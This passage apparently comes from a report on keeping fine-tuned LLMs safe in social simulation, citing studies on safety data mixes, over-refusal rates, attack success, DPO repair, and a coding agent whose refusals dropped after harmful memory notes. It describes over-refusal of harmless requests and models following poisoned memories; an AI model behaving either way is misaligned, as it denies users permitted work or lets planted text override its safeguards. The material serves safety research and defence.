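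Mixing safety examples into the training data is simpler. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. At that share, a loop that produces 1,000 rewrites would need about 53 extra examples. *In-Training Defenses* also found that carefully selected safety data worked best among the remedies it compared, and that the extra training grows in proportion to the data added.

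In *DataRx* (2026), adding more safety examples to mathematics training generally made models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. In some cases, a larger share of safety data made harmful requests succeed more often. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on harmful prompts alone refused 32–36% of ordinary harmless prompts and 74–84% of harmless prompts worded like attacks. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks reduced these refusal rates to 14–17% and 30–51%, but raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 2–3% to 5–8%.

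Over-refusal would be especially damaging in a social simulation. An agent that declines to haggle, insult a neighbour or conceal a criminal record spoils the scenario, and the agents most likely to decline are those playing people whose behaviour is hardest to study in other ways. Safety examples for a simulator should therefore include cases where the model should play an unpleasant character and cases where it should refuse a real request for help with harm.

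Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the smaller Base model afterwards by training it with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses. This raised its safe rate on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost. They consider this insufficient, and note that it needs outside data, extra computing and human supervision. For the coding agent with harmful notes, they added an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9% with no loss on ordinary programming tasks, but remained far below the original 99.4%.

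YuLan-OneSim's training produces a separate adapter, which allows an easier precaution: a research group can load the adapter only for simulations and use the original model for everything else. Before accepting a new adapter, the group could also compare the model's responses with and without it on a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones. To find out whether the simulated people lie more than real people do, the group would need a different test, using a task with existing human transcripts, such as price bargaining.
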